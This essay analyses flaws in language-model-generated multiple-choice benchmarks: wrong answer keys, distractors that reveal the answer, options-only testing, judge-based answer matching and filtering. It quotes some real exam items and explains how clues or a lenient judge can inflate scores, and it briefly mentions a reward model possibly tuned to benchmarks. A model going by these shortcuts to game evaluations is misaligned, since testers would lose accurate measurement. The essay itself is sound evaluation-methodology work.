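The wording problem may be partly fixable. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) describes an entry in a contest on "tip of the tongue" searches, in which people vaguely describe something they half-remember. The team had models write such queries from 100 Wikipedia articles, and these gave search results comparable to those from the contest's own queries on all but one measure. A model can apparently avoid a passage's wording when the task calls for vague descriptions.

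### A test of lookup

A clear advantage of passage-based questions is that anyone with the passage can check the answer key. Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues (2025), in *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale*, had GPT-4.1 write seven-option questions from papers on radiation and cancer biology. They stored each question with its source passage and a link to the paper, so a reviewer can compare the question with the passage. The Kaggle organisers gave up this advantage by keeping their passages private.

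Such questions can also be a valid test of lookup. Kucia and Gawlik still recommend generated questions for checking that a system can reach every part of a collection, because their generated questions drew on 165 sources and the students' questions drew on only 53. They would add 50 to 100 real questions before choosing a search method.

Wikipedia doesn't settle scientific questions such as why shower curtains move, but for some subjects the source document is the authority. If a question asks what current health guidance recommends, the guidance determines the correct answer, and a solver that reasons its way to a different one is wrong.

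A false passage can make a better lookup test. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write both passages and questions, and one passage named Alex Chen as the lead guitarist of a band called The Echoes. A solver without the passage answered Vic Briggs, who had played in a real band of that name. Liu and colleagues count this as a factual inconsistency, which would be a serious flaw in a test of knowledge, but it helps a lookup test separate solvers that read the passage from those that relied on memory.

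### Comparing scores with and without the passage

Testers can find out what a set of questions measures by running the same solver on it closed-book, with the source passage, and with an irrelevant passage of similar length. Liu and colleagues use the first two conditions. They call closed-book accuracy the "leakage error" and the gain from the correct passage the "answerability accuracy". A good lookup test has low leakage error and high answerability accuracy.

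| Questions | Solver | Closed-book | With text | Text supplied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASC, written by people | GPT-5 | 75% | 93% | source passage | Liu and colleagues |
| New questions by GPT-4o-mini, modelled on QASC | GPT-5 | 32% | 73% | source passage | Liu and colleagues |
| QASC with names and terms replaced | GPT-5 | 14% | 85% | source passage | Liu and colleagues |
| Cancer biology, written by GPT-4.1 | mean of eight small models | 62% | 75% | retrieved passages | Gokdemir and colleagues |
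| Cancer biology, written by experts | mean of eight small models | 47% | 54% | retrieved passages | Gokdemir and colleagues |

For the second row, GPT-4o-mini was instructed to write questions that nobody could answer without the passage, but GPT-5 still answered about a third of them. For the third row, Liu and colleagues replaced the things each question was about with others of the same kind that a model was unlikely to know. They made the same changes in the passage, then discarded every question that a model got right in any of three closed-book attempts. These steps remove most of the benefit of both memory and reasoning from background knowledge, so the fall from 75% to 14% doesn't show which of them GPT-5 had been using.

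The gains on the two cancer biology tests differ partly because of how the questions were written. Every question GPT-4.1 wrote has a passage in the collection that contains the answer, whereas the experts wrote theirs without consulting the collection. Some of the experts' questions also require arithmetic, which a passage may not help with.

Sometimes the comparison shows that a test can't measure lookup. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) reports results on 300 three-option legal questions. The solver answered 278 correctly from memory and 283 when given the relevant article. Even a perfect search could hardly improve on memory, so the paper doesn't treat answer accuracy as a measure of retrieval.

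The irrelevant passage tests the assumption, built into the formula for $S$, that bad search results do not lower the solver's score. Liu and colleagues found a case in which they did. On one set of questions written by GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18% closed-book, 64% with the correct passages and 7% with passages chosen by one retrieval system. If an irrelevant passage leaves the closed-book score unchanged, the gain from the correct passage must come from its content. If the score falls, the solver is relying on whatever text it receives, and a comparison of search systems will partly measure how much each system's bad results lower its score.

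Anyone could try this on the 200 published Kaggle items by tracing each one to its Wikipedia article. The shower-curtain item, for example, can be traced from its wording. With only 200 items, each score would have a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so the test could detect a large effect of the passage but not a small one.

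## Answer keys written by the model

A generator can mark the wrong option as correct even when it is given the right passage. It may misread the passage, choose the options badly or repeat an error about the subject that it learned in training.

### How a key goes wrong

The simplest errors in an answer key occur when the model misreads the source passage. In an invented example, a passage states that Johann Galle discovered Neptune and William Lassell discovered its moon Triton. The model writes a question about who discovered Triton and marks Galle as the correct answer. Anyone with the passage can catch this error.

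A distractor that is also true is harder to spot. The *QSolver Dataset* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, contains questions in the format of the Kaggle exam, including at least one published exam item. One question asks about the significance of probability amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the probabilities of quantum events. The keyed answer, E, describes them as the equivalent of conventional probabilities in quantum mechanics. Option D is the same sentence with "classical" in place of "quantum". A reader could take D to mean that amplitudes play the same role in quantum theory as ordinary probabilities do in classical mechanics, which is a fair description. The generator probably made D by changing one word of a true sentence, which doesn't guarantee that the new sentence is false.

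Each added option is another chance for a correct answer to be marked wrong. *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of MMLU, has up to ten options per question, many of them written by GPT-4-Turbo. The expert reviewers in *MMLU-Pro* (2024) found more than 2,000 correct options that had been marked wrong, and removed them.

Questions that ask for the false statement are especially risky, because their distractors have to be true. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo mostly wrote false distractors for such questions, so several options were correct. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) shows how much this can lower accuracy. One model answered 88.4% of 250 negatively worded questions correctly with their original options, but only 64.0% after the test makers added five borrowed ones. On 731 other questions, the longer list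 lowered its accuracy by 5.9 points. Some borrowed options may just have been tempting wrong answers, but that wouldn't easily explain why accuracy fell about four times as much on the negative questions.

Sometimes a model writes a question with no correct option. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports one example from a data science course, where teachers gave a model their course materials. About two thirds of the generated questions fell short of the teachers' aims, but their complaints also covered trivial questions and easy distractors, so this isn't a rate of key errors.

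A generator can also mark a popular misconception as the correct answer. Suppose the shower-curtain item asked what moves the curtain, and the answer key still said Bernoulli's principle. David Schmidt, whose simulation pointed to a vortex instead, objects in Scientific American's *Why Does the Shower Curtain Move Toward the Water?* that the principle doesn't take into account the droplets in a shower. This kind of error is the hardest to remove because the generator would probably give the same answer again if asked to check its work.

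### What a wrong key does to a score

Let $e$ be the share of items with a key error, $a$ the solver's accuracy on the correctly keyed items, and $m$ its chance of choosing the wrongly keyed option on the rest. The correctly keyed items contribute $(1-e)a$ to the score. On the others, the solver earns a point only by making the same choice as the generator, which contributes $em$. The observed score is

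$$S = (1-e)a + em.$$

Suppose 12% of the keys are wrong. A strong solver matches the key on 95% of the correctly keyed questions ($a = 0.95$) and 2% of the wrongly keyed ones ($m = 0.02$), so it scores $0.88 \times 0.95 + 0.12 \times 0.02 = 0.838$. A second solver resembles the generator, with $a = 0.90$ and $m = 0.70$. It scores $0.88 \times 0.90 + 0.12 \times 0.70 = 0.876$ and ranks first.

The second solver is wrong on at least 70% of the wrongly keyed items, so its true accuracy is at most $0.792 + 0.12 \times 0.30 = 0.828$. The strong solver's true accuracy is between 0.836 and 0.954, so the more accurate solver scores nearly four points lower on the benchmark.

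More generally, a solver that is $\Delta a$ less accurate on the sound items, but $\Delta m$ more likely to match the wrong keys, moves ahead once

$$e > \frac{\Delta a}{\Delta a + \Delta m}.$$

Here that is $0.05/(0.05 + 0.68)$, or just under 7%. With fewer key errors than that, the strong solver keeps its lead.

If $m$ is about the same for every solver, key errors lower the scores but mostly don't change the ranking. $m$ usually seems to be similar across solvers when an item has two defensible options. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes PubHealthBench, the source of the health-guidance questions that Feldman and colleagues later used to test search methods. Most of the benchmark's faulty items have a distractor as good as the keyed answer. Models still matched the key on 60% of the faulty items on average, so even a wide gap in ability may produce only a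 small gap in $m$.

$m$ can also differ a lot between models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined reward models, which score other models' answers and are often used in training. On items with apparently wrong keys, one reward model agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect that it was trained on data overlapping the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it to them. A high $m$ may therefore have causes other than resemblance to the generator.

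At the other extreme, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes corrections to a test of which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. On the 211 items whose key changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5. If each item had a single keyed answer, GPT-5.5 matched the old key on only 5 of the 211, which makes $m$ about 0.02. But models proposed the corrections, so the sample over-represents items on which models disagreed with the old key, and the true $m$ may be higher.

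The Kaggle exam's scoring rule, MAP@3, reduces the penalty, because a solver that ranks the true answer first and the key's answer second still earns half a point. If both solvers in the example earned half a point on every miss, their scores would be 0.919 and 0.938. The gap would halve, but the order would stay the same. The strong solver could score higher than the other only if it earned more per miss on average.

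MAP@3 scores also give a rough upper limit on $e$, the share of the exam's keys that are wrong. A solver that always puts the true answer first earns at most half a point on a wrongly keyed item, so its score can't exceed $1 - e/2$. If the tenth-placed team's system, which scored 0.923, never put a wrongly keyed option first, at most about 15% of the keys could be wrong. That assumption is generous, because the team had generated 150,000 practice items with GPT-3.5. If the system put the wrongly keyed option first on 60% of those items ($m = 0.6$), the limit rises to about 38%, which is too high to be informative.

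### How often generated keys are wrong

The best measurement comes from PubHealthBench. Harris and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write the seven-option questions. A model then screened the 15,666 candidates and flagged 1,226 as possibly faulty. Experts reviewed a random 800 questions from the final benchmark and judged 5.5% ambiguous or invalid (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 7.3%).

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found more errors in mathematics questions. They had seven models write questions and keys, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to check each key. Key accuracy ranged from 0.819 for Qwen-Plus to 0.927 for QwQ-32B. The mean was 0.877, which puts the error rate close to the 12% in the worked example. They also attributed most of the advantage that models had on tests they wrote themselves to wrong keys.

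Mathematics may be harder to key because the generator has to work out the answer, while the health questions came from guidance that states it. The two studies also checked their keys differently, and the figures from o3-mini depend on its own mistakes. Suppose it catches a share $s$ of the wrong keys and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the sound ones. It will then report an error rate of

$$\hat{e} = se + f(1-e).$$

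o3-mini would reject about 12% of the answer keys if 8% were wrong and it caught 90% of those but also rejected 5% of the sound ones. It would also reject 12% if 20% were wrong and it caught only 60% of those, without rejecting any sound keys.

A model judge is most likely to miss a wrong key when it would make the same mistake itself. It can also miss a second defensible answer if it stops after reaching the keyed one. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that human reviewers tended to accept answers that fitted a reasonable reading of the question, while model judges tended to reject those that did not match the key. The judges in that study were grading answers rather than checking keys, but a judge that defers to the key when grading may also defer to it when asked to check it.

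### Human-written keys are wrong too

Answer keys written by people also contain many errors. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts re-check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were faulty. Of the 100 virology questions, 57 were faulty, including 33 with a wrong key and 14 that were unclear. Some MMLU questions have no correct option, possibly because somebody dropped it when cutting five options to four.

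In virology, removing the faulty questions moved one Llama model from 16th place to a tie for first. It had been only three answers behind the leaders on the original 100 questions, and a ranking that close can easily change when a third of the keys are wrong.

GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, has similar problems. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) build on an earlier review that found 88 of 997 questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key. Their own expert found 16 more faulty questions. They report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the third-lowest score before the test was revised and the second-highest afterwards.

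They also count grading faults, in which the key is right but the program rejects a correct answer. For a question about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Multiple-choice tests like the Kaggle exam largely avoid this problem because the solver only names a letter.

Experts can also write faulty answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions written by specialists. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were incorrect or misleading. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question during the exam's creation.

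| Test | Who wrote it | Faulty items | Who judged them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealthBench | Llama 3.3, then a model screen | 5.5% | experts | Harris and colleagues |
| Mathematics items | seven models | 7% to 18% | o3-mini | Yuan and colleagues |
| MMLU | people | 6.5% | experts | Gema and colleagues |
| GSM8K | people | 8.8%, before the 16 additions | earlier reviewers | Truong, Tu and colleagues |
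| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | people | about 29% | people and AI | The Decoder |

The studies define faulty items differently, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, generated keys don't look clearly worse than human ones, and a well-screened generated test can be comparable to MMLU.

For comparing solvers, though, I think the same error rate is more worrying in a generated test than in a human-written one. Many human errors are accidents that no solver has a particular reason to repeat. In a Thai exam that Truong, Tu and colleagues examined, for example, software had misread the numeral seven as the similar-looking three. A generator's errors are ones that a language model has already made, so similar models may well make them again. The contrast isn't complete, because solvers can memorise human errors. Gema and colleagues suspect this happened in professional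 law and formal logic, where they found that some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones.

Key errors of either kind also account for a larger share of the lost marks as solvers improve. With $e = 0.05$ and $m = 0$, a solver that is 99% accurate on sound items loses about 6% of the marks, and key errors cause more than four fifths of that loss. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of physics tests drawn from public sources in which experts blamed the benchmark or its grading program in 148 of 152 cases and the model in the other four.

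### Checking and repairing a key

Experts could check every item, but they are expensive and don't always agree. Gema and colleagues had three annotators check the same subjects for faulty questions. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 1 (perfect) for formal logic but 0.64 for human sexuality. An expert who sees the proposed key may also accept it too readily.

A cheaper method is to have a model solve each item without seeing the key, and keep only the items on which its answer matches. The score formula shows how well this works, because the share of items kept is simply the checker's score. The error rate among them is

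$$e' = \frac{em}{(1-e)a + em}.$$

Using the strong solver from the worked example as the checker cuts the error rate from 12% to about 0.3%, but using the solver that resembles the generator cuts it only to 9.6%. The second checker would remove 3.6% of the items because their keys were wrong, and another 8.8% that had correct keys but that it answered incorrectly. The remaining items also couldn't be used to measure that checker, because it would score 100% if it gave the same answers again.

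Voting among several models helps if they make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority is wrong on at most 2.8% of the items. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. Yuan and colleagues tried a variant in which they showed each generator the other models' answers and let it revise its key. Mean key accuracy rose only from 0.877 to 0.892. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved from 0.833 to 0.884, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.900 to 0.891, a change small enough to be chance. The mean gain may have been small partly because each generator made the final decision on its own key.

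*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* has models propose corrections to the answer key, which independent experts accept or reject under a rule fixed in advance, so a majority of models can't change the key by itself. The experts spend their time on the items most likely to be wrong, but they never see an error that every model shares.

Testers can also find suspect questions by looking at which test-takers answer them correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses a simple version of this method, in which the researchers re-read every question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys among 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school statistics exam, and none among 48 in two other exams. Other questions with very low scores were difficult or depended on an image.

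Truong, Tu and colleagues use a more systematic version, based on the assumption that a solver's total score captures its ability $\theta$. It follows that the chance of answering item $j$ correctly is

$$P_j(\theta) = \sigma(\theta - z_j),$$

where $z_j$ is the item's difficulty and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Stronger solvers should therefore do better on every item, and success on one item should go with success on the others. A wrong key reverses this pattern, because the solvers that know the answer lose the point. Experts inspected the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks, OpenBookQA among them, and in the best case confirmed that 42 of the 50 were faulty.

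A sound item can show the same pattern if it depends on a skill that otherwise strong models lack. The method also needs answers from many different models, and Truong, Tu and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. A newly generated test has no such answers yet, so someone has to pay to run the models on it first.

Land and Bikel allow each item its own floor $c$, ceiling $d$ and steepness $k$:

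$$P(\theta) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma(k(\theta - b)),$$

where $b$ is again difficulty. For each item they fit the curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1, so that the strongest solvers eventually match the key, and once with it fixed at 0, so that they eventually stop matching it. If the second curve fits the answers better, the key is suspect. They applied this to 114 models and about 19,000 items, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious items turned out to be wrongly keyed.

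This figure is less reliable than it looks, because the reference verdicts came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel also had to set aside 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, since such items can't separate strong solvers from weak ones. On most of these items, the models' shared answer matched the key. If all the solvers share the generator's misconception, a wrongly keyed item will be in this group and appear correct.

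### How many items to check by hand

Estimating the error rate takes much less work than repairing the whole key. For a random sample and a 95% confidence interval of $\pm d$, the number of items needed is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e(1-e)}{d^2}.$$

If $e$ is around 0.12, estimating it within five percentage points requires a sample of 163 items, within three points 451, and within two points 1,015. For a test of 4,000 items, like the hidden part of the Kaggle exam, the sample needed for three-point accuracy falls to about 405, because it is a noticeable share of the test. If the organisers chose their 200 published items at random, experts could still use those to estimate the exam's error rate within about 4.5 points.

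Larger samples don't correct for checkers who miss errors, so two experts should judge each item independently and then settle their disagreements. Learning whether key errors have changed a ranking takes more data. With $e = 0.12$, a sample of 451 contains only about 54 wrongly keyed items, enough to estimate a solver's $m$ to within about 13 percentage points at worst. Testers who mainly care about the ranking can skip estimating $m$ and rescore the solvers on the checked items with the corrected key.

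## Wrong options and the clues they leave

A language model that has the right answer can make a wrong one by changing a few words. *Proof2Hybrid* (2025), a method for building mathematics tests, uses models to make true statements false by altering their keywords, conditions or formulas. The prompt in *Programming with Data* (2026) specifies particular kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a necessary condition.

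The Kaggle item on Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), the rival to dark matter, looks like the result of such editing. As *Kaggle* shows, all five options begin "MOND is a theory that". Slightly shortened, they continue:

- A: reduces the observed missing mass
- B: increases the discrepancy
- C: explains the missing mass
- D: reduces the discrepancy
- E: eliminates the observed missing mass

The keyed answer to the preceding item is D. The next published item asks for a definition of dynamic scaling. Three of its options say that the term refers to "the evolution of" something, and the other two say "the non-evolution of". Hardly anyone would write "non-evolution" except to make a true sentence false. A solver who rules out those two options and guesses among the other three raises their expected MAP@3 from 0.367 to 0.611.

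### How the right answer stands out

Writing distractors by editing a true statement can reveal which option is the key. If each distractor changes a different detail, it differs from the key in one detail and from every other distractor in two. A solver can then find the key by choosing the option most like the others, without understanding any of them.

The MOND options are less regular, but only A and D share both their verb and their object with other options. Guessing between those two gives an expected score of 0.75. A rule like this is easy to find once you know the answer key, so a single item is weak evidence.

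Length and format can also give the answer away. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from MMLU-Pro. One question asks which parts of a eukaryotic cell are missing from bacteria. The keyed answer lists six parts and every other option lists three. Another asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands. Nine options have the unit J/K, and the keyed answer is 0, with no unit. Given the whole question, Gemma 3 27B calculated only the entropy gained by the gas and chose 3.2 J/K, when picking the one option without a unit would have given the keyed answer.

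*D-GEN* (2025) includes a question asking for the sum of 1/6 and 1/8, whose correct answer is written "7 over 24". One human-written distractor is "2 over 14", which a pupil would get by adding the numerators and the denominators separately. The model's distractors are "5/24", "9/24" and "11/48". If these replaced the human-written ones, the correct answer would be the only option containing the word "over".

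Mixing options from two sources can also leave a clue. The five borrowed options in each *Turkish MMLU Pro* question average 18 characters, compared with 24 for the original five. The correct answer is always one of the originals, so a solver that recognises the borrowed options has only five left to consider. Options written by a model may be even easier to recognise. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that wrong options from different models resemble one another but are generally unlike those written by people.

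### Hiding the question

In an options-only test, the solver sees the options without the question and has to pick the one marked correct. Random guessing among five options gives 20% accuracy on average. A score clearly above that shows that the options contain information about which one is marked correct, provided that the solver isn't just favouring a position where the marked answer appears more often.

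Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, shows how to check for this, using a four-option exam for Ukrainian judges. On 8,128 of its questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without seeing the question, which looks like a sign of clues. But it had answered A 92% of the time, and A was the key for 29% of the items. If a solver chooses position $j$ with frequency $q_j$, and the key is there with frequency $g_j$, habit alone earns

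$$\sum_j q_j g_j.$$

For Llama this comes to 28.7%, so almost none of its score came from the content of the options.

A stricter check puts the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and measures the solver's accuracy each time. If the solver ignores the content, the four accuracies add up to 100%, however strongly it favors some positions. On 400 items that had already passed a filter for option clues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% with the correct answer at A and 65% with it at D. The four accuracies added up to 143%, so Sonnet strongly favored D over A but was also using the content.

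A high score from the options alone doesn't show that a solver relied on clues when it had the full question. Chandak and colleagues say this about their own results, and a later audit supports them. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used models to flag flawed items in 12 benchmarks, then tested ten models on the full questions. Average accuracy was 77% on items flagged for clues in their options, the same as on the rest. Removing the flagged items didn't change the ranking of the ten models. The comparison is rough, because the flagged items may have been harder in other ways, but large gains from clues should have been visible.

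Anyone could run a rough version of this test on the 200 published Kaggle items. Random guessing would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so accuracy above about 26% would be hard to attribute to luck. Retraining the BERT baseline without the questions would also show how much of its 0.545 score came from the options.

### Do models leave more clues than people?

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models the options-only test on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model clearly beat a baseline that always chose the position where the correct answer appeared most often. The largest margin, 33 percentage points, came on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones.

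Memorised answers don't seem to explain these results. When the models saw the question with four blank options, or with four copies of the right answer, they did little better than the baseline. Balepur and colleagues also showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so some of the information must have come from comparing the options.

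Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 23% before this training and 41% after training on other items.

To compare tests with different numbers of options, suppose that clues reveal the key on a share $x$ of the items and the solver guesses among $k$ options on the rest. Its score $s$ is then $x + (1-x)/k$, which gives

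$$x = \frac{s - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

| Benchmark | Who wrote the wrong options | Chance | Trained options-only score | Share given away, $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | people | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | people and GPT-4-Turbo | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | experts with models | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | people | 50% | 83% | 66% |

The scores are from Chandak and colleagues, who suspect that model-written options make the problem worse. They also obtained 61% on the *YourBench* version of MMLU, for which a model wrote every question and option. But the highest score is on TruthfulQA v2, which people wrote. MMLU-Pro also uses a filtered set of MMLU's questions, so the added options may not be the only reason its score differs from MMLU's.

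The trained model may simply have learned to recognise GPT-4-Turbo's writing. On an MMLU question with four original options and six added ones, a solver that could discard the additions and then use the clues already in MMLU would score about 39%, close to the trained model's 41%. Chandak and colleagues don't test this explanation.

It would also help explain why *BenchMarker* found no increase in clues, with 12% of items flagged in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Balepur and colleagues used general-purpose models that had no training on either test, so they could not have learned how MMLU-Pro's added options tend to look. They did find other faults in the MMLU-Pro distractors. The share of items flagged for implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share flagged for more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one item about the change in an element's atomic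 number, the keyed answer is "zero", and a model-written distractor, "does not change", means the same thing.

Direct comparisons of model-written and human-written wrong options are rarer and smaller. Ovcharov gave Sonnet 4.6 the options without the question for 113 questions from the Ukrainian exam. It picked the correct answer 38.1% of the time when it had written the wrong options itself, and 27.4% of the time when humans had written them. The difference is 12 questions, and the confidence intervals overlap.

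*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) is a test of nonverbal social reasoning in early childhood. In one part of the test, each item has one distractor from an expert and two from the model Qwen3-VL-32B. When solvers answered wrongly, they chose the expert's distractor 22.1% of the time and each of the model's about 39.0% of the time. Equally attractive distractors would each get 33.3%, so the model's were more tempting. Test writers usually want tempting distractors, but some of the model's may have been tempting because they were also defensible answers.

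Model-written options don't have to give the answer away. *SciCustom* (2026) reports that accuracy on its generated science questions fell to 22%, close to guessing, when the solver saw the options and a simplified question but not the scientific context.

These results make it likely that model-written distractors contain more clues that a trained solver can find, but they are much weaker evidence that an ordinary solver benefits from those clues. Clues that training can reveal matter more than usual for the Kaggle exam, because entrants trained their systems on imitations of it.

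### Guessing the missing question

A solver may answer correctly without seeing the question because it has inferred the question from the options. *BenchMarker* gives an example with four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A solver might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer correctly from what it knows. The second method requires some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

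The 2024 study looked for this by having a model write the question it thought was missing and then answer it. The researchers examined 43 cases from ARC in which the invented question made sense and the model chose the key. In 42% of them, the invented question had the same meaning as the original.

Newer models do this more often. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the options-only test and read samples of the reasoning the models wrote before answering. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. When models guessed the missing question and then chose the right option, the guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose wrongly. Other reasoning was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. The written reasoning passed three basic checks of faithfulness,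 including whether it mentioned clues that the researchers had planted, although such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

*BenchMarker* counts an item as flawed only if models find the correct answer without seeing the question and also fail to guess what the question was. The second condition lowers the share of flawed items in TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. Another model judges whether the guessed question matches the original, and it agreed with human judgements on shortcuts 82% of the time.

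This objection applies strongly to the Kaggle exam. The MOND options name their subject and make complete claims about it, so a physicist could pick the true one without seeing the question. A high options-only score from a capable model would therefore be hard to interpret. A small model that knows little physics would suit this test better because it would have to rely more on the form of the options.

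By contrast, short options that only point to statements in the question reveal almost nothing about the answer. In LEXam, a set of law exam questions, the options are references such as "i and iii", and Ovcharov found that accuracy from the options alone was at chance.

### Rewriting and shuffling

The simplest fix is to give all the options the same form. *Programming with Data* asks for distractors that match the right answer in length and style, typically 20 to 60 words each with the same grammatical structure. This should remove clues such as a missing unit or an unusually long answer, but the right answer can still share the most words with the other options.

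To remove that clue, a writer can vary two details independently. Two versions of each detail give four possible statements. Each shares one detail with each of two others and none with the third, so no statement stands out as the most similar to the rest. But a distractor that closely imitates the key can still be true. In one *D-GEN* item, the keyed answer is the logical formula $P \equiv (D \bullet G)$ and a generated distractor is $P \equiv (G \bullet D)$. The two formulas have the same form and, because the dot stands for "and", the same meaning.

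The options should also belong to the same category. In the study of reasoning models, one question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, a car engine, without seeing the question, because the other options were all kitchen items: a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly chose the bottle.

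Asking a model to do this kind of rewriting is risky. In *BenchMarker*, three models tried to correct TruthfulQA items after being told which writing rules each item broke. The share of items with at least two faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced a new fault into more than half the items.

Rewriting distractors can also go too far. Ovcharov reports that replacing them in the Ukrainian exam lowered options-only accuracy to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. The options then still contain a clue, because a solver can reject whichever one looks best and guess among the other three. This would score $(1 - 0.168)/3$, or 27.7%, which is only slightly above chance, though a cleverer strategy might do better.

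Using several generators is another common precaution. *Proof2Hybrid* takes two distractors from each of five models so that no single model's habits dominate. This probably helps less than one might expect from five models, because their distractors resemble one another so much.

Distractor quality also matters when people train solvers on generated questions. *SUREON* (2026), which built a benchmark from surgical videos, trained the same model on two sets of 176,600 questions. The model scored 22.4% on the final test after training with the original distractors, and 39.5% after training with distractors that a generator wrote using retrieved material.

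Shuffling the options is easy and prevents the correct answer from appearing more often in one position. The *Kaggle* notebook shuffles them during training for a similar reason, so that the solver learns to use their content instead of their order. But shuffling doesn't remove clues in the wording, so an option such as "non-evolution" looks odd in any position.

### Dropping the options

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options and using a method they call answer matching. The model being tested answers in its own words, and a second model, the judge, decides whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. This is much easier than deciding whether an answer is right without a reference, because the judge doesn't need to solve the problem.

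They tested this on hard competition problems from MATH, whose free-form answers software can check reliably. They measured agreement with that software on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the keyed answer and 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice scores for the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because the solver picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without seeing the choices.

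On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best judges agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points when models answered without the options, and several models changed rank. Testing without options cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer answers when they had options to compare.

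Many questions can't be answered without their options. The published MOND item, for example, begins "Which of the following statements". A solver could answer one of the entrants' practice items, on how MOND affects the missing mass, without seeing the options, but it may have several good answers that the original options excluded. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single answer. This removed more than half of MMLU-Pro, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of the questions that remained.

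Answer matching also doesn't correct errors in the answer key. If GPT-3.5 marked a false statement as correct, the judge will reject a true answer because it doesn't match.

The judge adds errors of its own. Let $p$ be the share of a solver's answers that really match the key, $\beta$ the share of those that the judge wrongly rejects, and $\alpha$ the share of the others that it wrongly accepts. The observed score is

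$$S = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

Suppose two solvers both have $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.03$. One gives plain answers, and the judge accepts 2% of its wrong answers. The other hedges, and the judge accepts 10% of its wrong answers. Their scores are 0.590 and 0.622, although their true accuracy is the same.

A solver might exploit the judge in Chandak and colleagues by listing several possible answers, because the judge's instructions allow extra answers as long as the response covers everything in the key. Chandak and colleagues found that the rankings changed little across three judges, and they saw no sign that a judge favoured its own answers, but they didn't test solvers designed to fool the judge. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that a solver which does well only with the judge arouses suspicion.

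## Filtering questions by a model's judgement

After a generator writes the questions, keys and distractors, test makers usually discard some items, often using a model to choose which. They use three kinds of filter.

A difficulty filter has a model answer each question and removes the question if the answer matches the answer key. This removes trivial questions and many whose options contain clues. The filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps ambiguous questions and questions with wrong keys, because even a model that is accurate on the subject will often give an answer that differs from the key.

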